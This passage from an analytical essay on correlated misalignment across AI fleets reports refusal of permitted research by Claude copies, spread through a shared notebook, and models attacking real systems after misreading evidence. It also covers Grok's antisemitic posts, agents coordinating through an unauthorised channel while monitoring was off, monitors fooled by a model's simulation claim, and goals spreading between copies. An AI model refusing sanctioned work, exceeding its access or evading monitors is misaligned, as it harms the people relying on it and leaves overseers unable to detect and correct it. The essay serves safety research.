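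Anderson gives no count of the runs, so the incident shows that coordination between runs can happen but not how often. It is still a serious problem for repeated sampling. An evaluator who runs a model 100 times normally treats the runs as 100 independent draws given the model and the task. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 because of material that runs left for one another, 100 runs carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Order also matters, because the first run cannot read what the hundredth leaves behind. The measured rate then depends on how many copies ran earlier and whether anybody cleaned up after them, so it no longer measures the propensity of a copy working alone.

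### A false statement in the prompt

The four incidents that Anthropic (2026) examined in an alignment assessment involved no coordination. They came from seven runs, and in each run a single copy worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. Three incidents were one run each, and the fourth consisted of four runs of the same evaluation. The models were Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model.

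In every run, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, where it gained access to other people's systems. One outside partner had built all the evaluations. Because the four models had different weights, an assessor could not have found this common cause by studying any one model. Their failures were linked by the partner's mistake as well as by whatever their training had in common.

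The four runs of Opus 4.7 all attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target in the exercise. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the task. So four copies made the same error without any contact, much as some of Knight and Leveson's students did when they wrote their programs separately. Whether Opus 4.7 almost always made this error depends on how many other runs met the same situation. Four attacks in four runs would suggest a very high propensity in that context, while four in 400 would suggest about 1%.

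The false statement was only part of the cause. On 30 July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote, and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, they were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy in the incident had been. The long context had apparently changed how a model with the same weights interpreted the same evidence.

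Anthropic also restarted models from points within the transcripts and let them continue. The internal research model had originally stopped its attack once it realised that the internet was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. An assessor with only the original transcript would have judged stopping to be typical, although a fleet of copies in that position would mostly have continued the attack. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little when Anthropic made the environment look more real, and it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

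Unusually, the number of transcripts searched is known. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, a rate of one run in about 23,500. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other case as serious, for a total of seven runs, or one in about 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000 because they average over different mixtures of contexts, and neither is a property of any one model.

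In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models acted only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which this time was true. Taken at face value, the improvement matters more for harms that require every copy to act than for harms that a single copy can cause. If ten copies faced this situation independently, the chance that at least one took the harmful action would fall only from practically 100% to 97%, while the chance that all ten did would fall from about 11% to about 1 in 170,000.

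The numerator may also be too small, because the wider search could have missed incidents. In that search, a simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time if its misses were independent. Its misses may be correlated, though. In a separate test, Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

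### A changed prompt and a research notebook

In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions that its model Grok received when replying to posts on X. For about 16 hours, the account produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the instructions, not the underlying model, and withdrew them. Every copy behind the account had received the change at once, so their shared propensity to write such posts there rose and fell with the prompt while the weights stayed the same. An estimate of that propensity made the week before would have been far too low during the incident.

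Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* treats the same episode as a case of a character trait spreading during deployment. This is compatible with the first explanation, because Grok's replies were public and later copies could read them along with users' posts. The two causes would have different remedies. Deleting earlier Grok posts would have helped if Grok was partly imitating them. If the instructions alone were enough, copies without access to X would have behaved the same way under them.

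Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a less visible case, a refusal by Claude. In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones, and Anthropic found out only three days later, when somebody read the work notebook. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on the blog thezvi.

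When several agents share a notebook, one agent's objection can spread through it until all of them refuse. Agents can also reach the same refusal separately, because they have the same weights and received the same uncomfortable request. Giving the task to fresh copies without the notebook would distinguish these cases. If those copies also all refused, the notebook only recorded a propensity to refuse that was already close to one.

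Whether the refusals count as misbehaviour is debatable. Anthropic found them troubling, but Mowshowitz thinks the company had asked for something highly dual-use and should want Claude to be able to refuse openly. Either way, one project lost three days of work because every copy failed together, and using more copies would not have prevented it.

### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

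Developers have their own terms for how misbehaviour is spread over a fleet. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview distinguished two kinds of misalignment. A model is coherently misaligned if it is well described as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent, and misaligned computation affects most of its actions. Such an agent might be careful and look normal in many situations. Misalignment is context-dependent if only certain inputs bring it out and the model is genuinely safe otherwise.

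Anthropic treats these as two ends of a spectrum, and suggests measuring coherence by the fraction κ of possible inputs that elicit misaligned computation. The shared propensity θ, by contrast, is how often copies misbehave. If a copy can misbehave only when its computation is misaligned, and we weight inputs by how often they occur in deployment, θ cannot exceed κ, but it can be far smaller. For example, a coherently misaligned model that is waiting for a good opportunity has a κ near one and a θ near zero.

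Two models can also have the same θ but pose quite different risks. Suppose one is misaligned in every context and misbehaves in 0.09% of episodes in each. The other is misaligned in 1 context in 1,000, where it misbehaves 90% of the time. Both have a θ of 0.09%.

| 1,000 copies | Misaligned everywhere, acts 0.09% of the time | Misaligned in 1 context in 1,000, acts 90% of the time there |
|---|---|---|
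| Separate random contexts: chance of at least one case | 59% | 59% |
| One random context for all: chance of at least one case | 59% | 0.1% |
| One random context for all: average number of cases if any | 1.5 | 900 |

If the copies have separate contexts, counting cases cannot distinguish the two fleets. If they share a context, the second fleet rarely fails, but when it does, almost all of its copies fail. Misalignment of the first sort gives every surface a similar group-level propensity, so evidence from one surface bears directly on the others. Misalignment of the second sort gives a few groups a very high propensity and the rest none, so an assessor who has not sampled those few groups learns little about them.

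The first column is artificial, because a coherent agent would probably not act at random. If it acted only when it saw a good opportunity, its copies would misbehave only in a few contexts, as a context-dependent model's copies would. The two would differ in the computations behind their good behaviour, which cannot be identified from outcomes alone.

Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more severe than context-dependent misalignment. A coherently misaligned model has more opportunities to act, can cooperate with its copies across contexts, and is more likely to stay misaligned through training by behaving carefully. Coherent misalignment is also easier to detect, since more inputs elicit it. Anthropic tested its auditing methods on a model that it had deliberately trained to insert flaws in code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour,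 but Anthropic's monitoring of the model's work caught it. The company therefore relies more on monitoring and trial use than on audits for context-dependent misalignment.

Anthropic sees a further advantage in context-dependent misalignment, since copies that rarely misbehave can supervise others, "provided we expect their alignment failures to be independent". This condition is hard to meet when the supervisor is a copy of the same model, because it reads much of what the supervised copy has read and may be in the same bad context. In the second fleet above, a supervisor with an independent context would have a 0.09% chance of being compromised. If it shared the context and failed at the same rate as the copy it was checking, the chance would be 90%. Anthropic ran small tests in which one copy could overlook another's misconduct and saw nothing concerning, but it describes the scenarios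 as probably not very realistic.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misalignment changed as follows during 2026:

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | low |

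The February rating, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers sabotage, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access in ways that make later catastrophes more likely. The company believed that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent goals and that its ability to deceive was too limited to invalidate the evidence. In April it called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released but rated the risk higher because the model was more capable and worked with less supervision. The June rating comes from a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Anthropic (2026) first printed "low" in its summary, then corrected it to "very low" to match the main text.

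The August report appeared on the 14th and covers the period to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). It redefines misalignment as a property of a single computation in a given context. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, and if it could plausibly affect the output. The report also separates coherence, which is whether the model pursues a consistent goal, from pervasiveness, which is how wide a range of inputs elicits the misalignment. The April document had combined the two.

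Anthropic then defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. For harm that arises naturally and follows one of eight listed pathways, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control, it splits the total into three terms:

risk = Σᵢ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that misalignment of kind i occurs, hᵢ is the expected harm if it does, and uᵢ is the fraction of that harm left after mitigation.

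| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | expected harm low | likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | very unlikely | somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | expected harm low, with less confidence | likely |

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that it is a useful way to think, since nobody can measure the terms. Correlation between copies makes the terms harder to estimate. Suppose nine incidents in ten involve one copy and would each cause one unit of harm, of which the company prevents 99%. The tenth involves 1,000 copies and would cause 1,000 units of harm, of which the company prevents half. The average harm is 100.9 units and the average unprevented share is 5.9%, so multiplying them gives about 6 units of unprevented harm per incident. The true average is about 50, because the largest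 incidents are also the hardest to stop. The identity still holds, since uᵢ is a fraction of harm. The error comes from estimating uᵢ by the proportion of incidents the company catches, and most of the incidents it could learn from are small.

The case for mitigation depends even more directly on an assumption about independence. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times, often where monitors could see it, and that Anthropic would then catch at least one attempt and act. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, it catches at least one of 20 attempts 98.8% of the time. If instead there is a 20% chance that the monitor can detect that kind of attempt every time, and it otherwise misses them all, the chance of catching at least one is still 20%.

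According to the August report, a second stage of filtering cuts the monitors' false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the true ones. Mowshowitz points out that losing true alarms is probably fine if the losses are random but a real problem if they follow a pattern. The Mythos 5 transcript that persuaded some monitors is an example of a pattern, since other copies reasoning the same way would presumably have persuaded them too.

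Anthropic raised its overall rating to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents and its greater uncertainty, but suggested that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz would be inclined to say "medium". He objects that the company overlooked unintended internet access in about 141,000 runs until OpenAI's troubles prompted a search, which makes it hard to be confident that it would notice serious misbehaviour. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the context that triggers it might be one where the model has a lot to gain.

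### Critics who expect misalignment to spread

Anderson calls Anthropic's assessments of present risk broadly reasonable, but believes that the August report underestimates very widespread correlated failures. In Anderson's view, a group of copies could suddenly become misaligned even if none of them had a goal that persists across contexts. Misaligned ideas could spread from agent to agent, as may have happened on the message board, or many agents could encounter the same feature of a shared environment, such as a file in the code repository that all of a company's agents use. Anthropic had mentioned the second possibility in April, writing that context-dependent misalignment could produce cooperation if the same triggers were present in many similar contexts. It expected such misaligned behaviour to be neither strategic nor covert, and to coincide only rarely with a good opportunity to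 do harm.

Redwood Research focuses on the spread of goals between copies, which it considers the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future. A model that is hostile from the start has to hide this throughout training and testing, while one that starts out mostly benign has nothing to hide. A few copies might adopt ambitious goals after receiving unusually ambitious tasks, then pass them on through shared code, memory files or altered prompts. Long-term goals are especially likely to spread, because a copy that has one gains from recruiting others. Redwood thinks this is still quite unlikely with current models, which are not reliable, stealthy or far-sighted enough.

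If misbehaviour spreads between copies, solo tests would be misleading even if they measured θ perfectly. Suppose each misbehaving copy leads R others to misbehave, on average. As long as R is below one and most of the fleet is still unaffected, one original case produces 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) cases in all. The fleet's rate is then twice the solo rate when R is 0.5 and ten times the solo rate when R is 0.9. If R is above one, misbehaviour can keep spreading until it runs out of susceptible copies. A small change in how much copies read of one another's work could therefore matter more than a large reduction in θ.

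Redwood praises Anthropic for analysing spread in its April report, and found no such analysis in the system cards and safety reports it examined from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta. But it complains that Anthropic's overall conclusions ignored the analysis and implicitly assumed that the model's motivations at the start of deployment would last. It wants Anthropic to add spread as a separate risk pathway. Anthropic's main reason for not worrying was that Mythos Preview could not plan and act stealthily enough to avoid notice. Redwood expects this limitation to disappear soon. Past deployments without spread would then be weak evidence against future spread, since the capabilities that make it possible would be new.

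The Hugging Face attack supports the critics in part. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel, and they didn't need much stealth because OpenAI had turned the monitoring off. The attack is weaker evidence that ambitious goals spread, since the agents pursued only the answers to their test. Anderson still concludes from it that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, preferably from a different family. The two-agent missions described earlier suggest that this would help but would not make failures independent.
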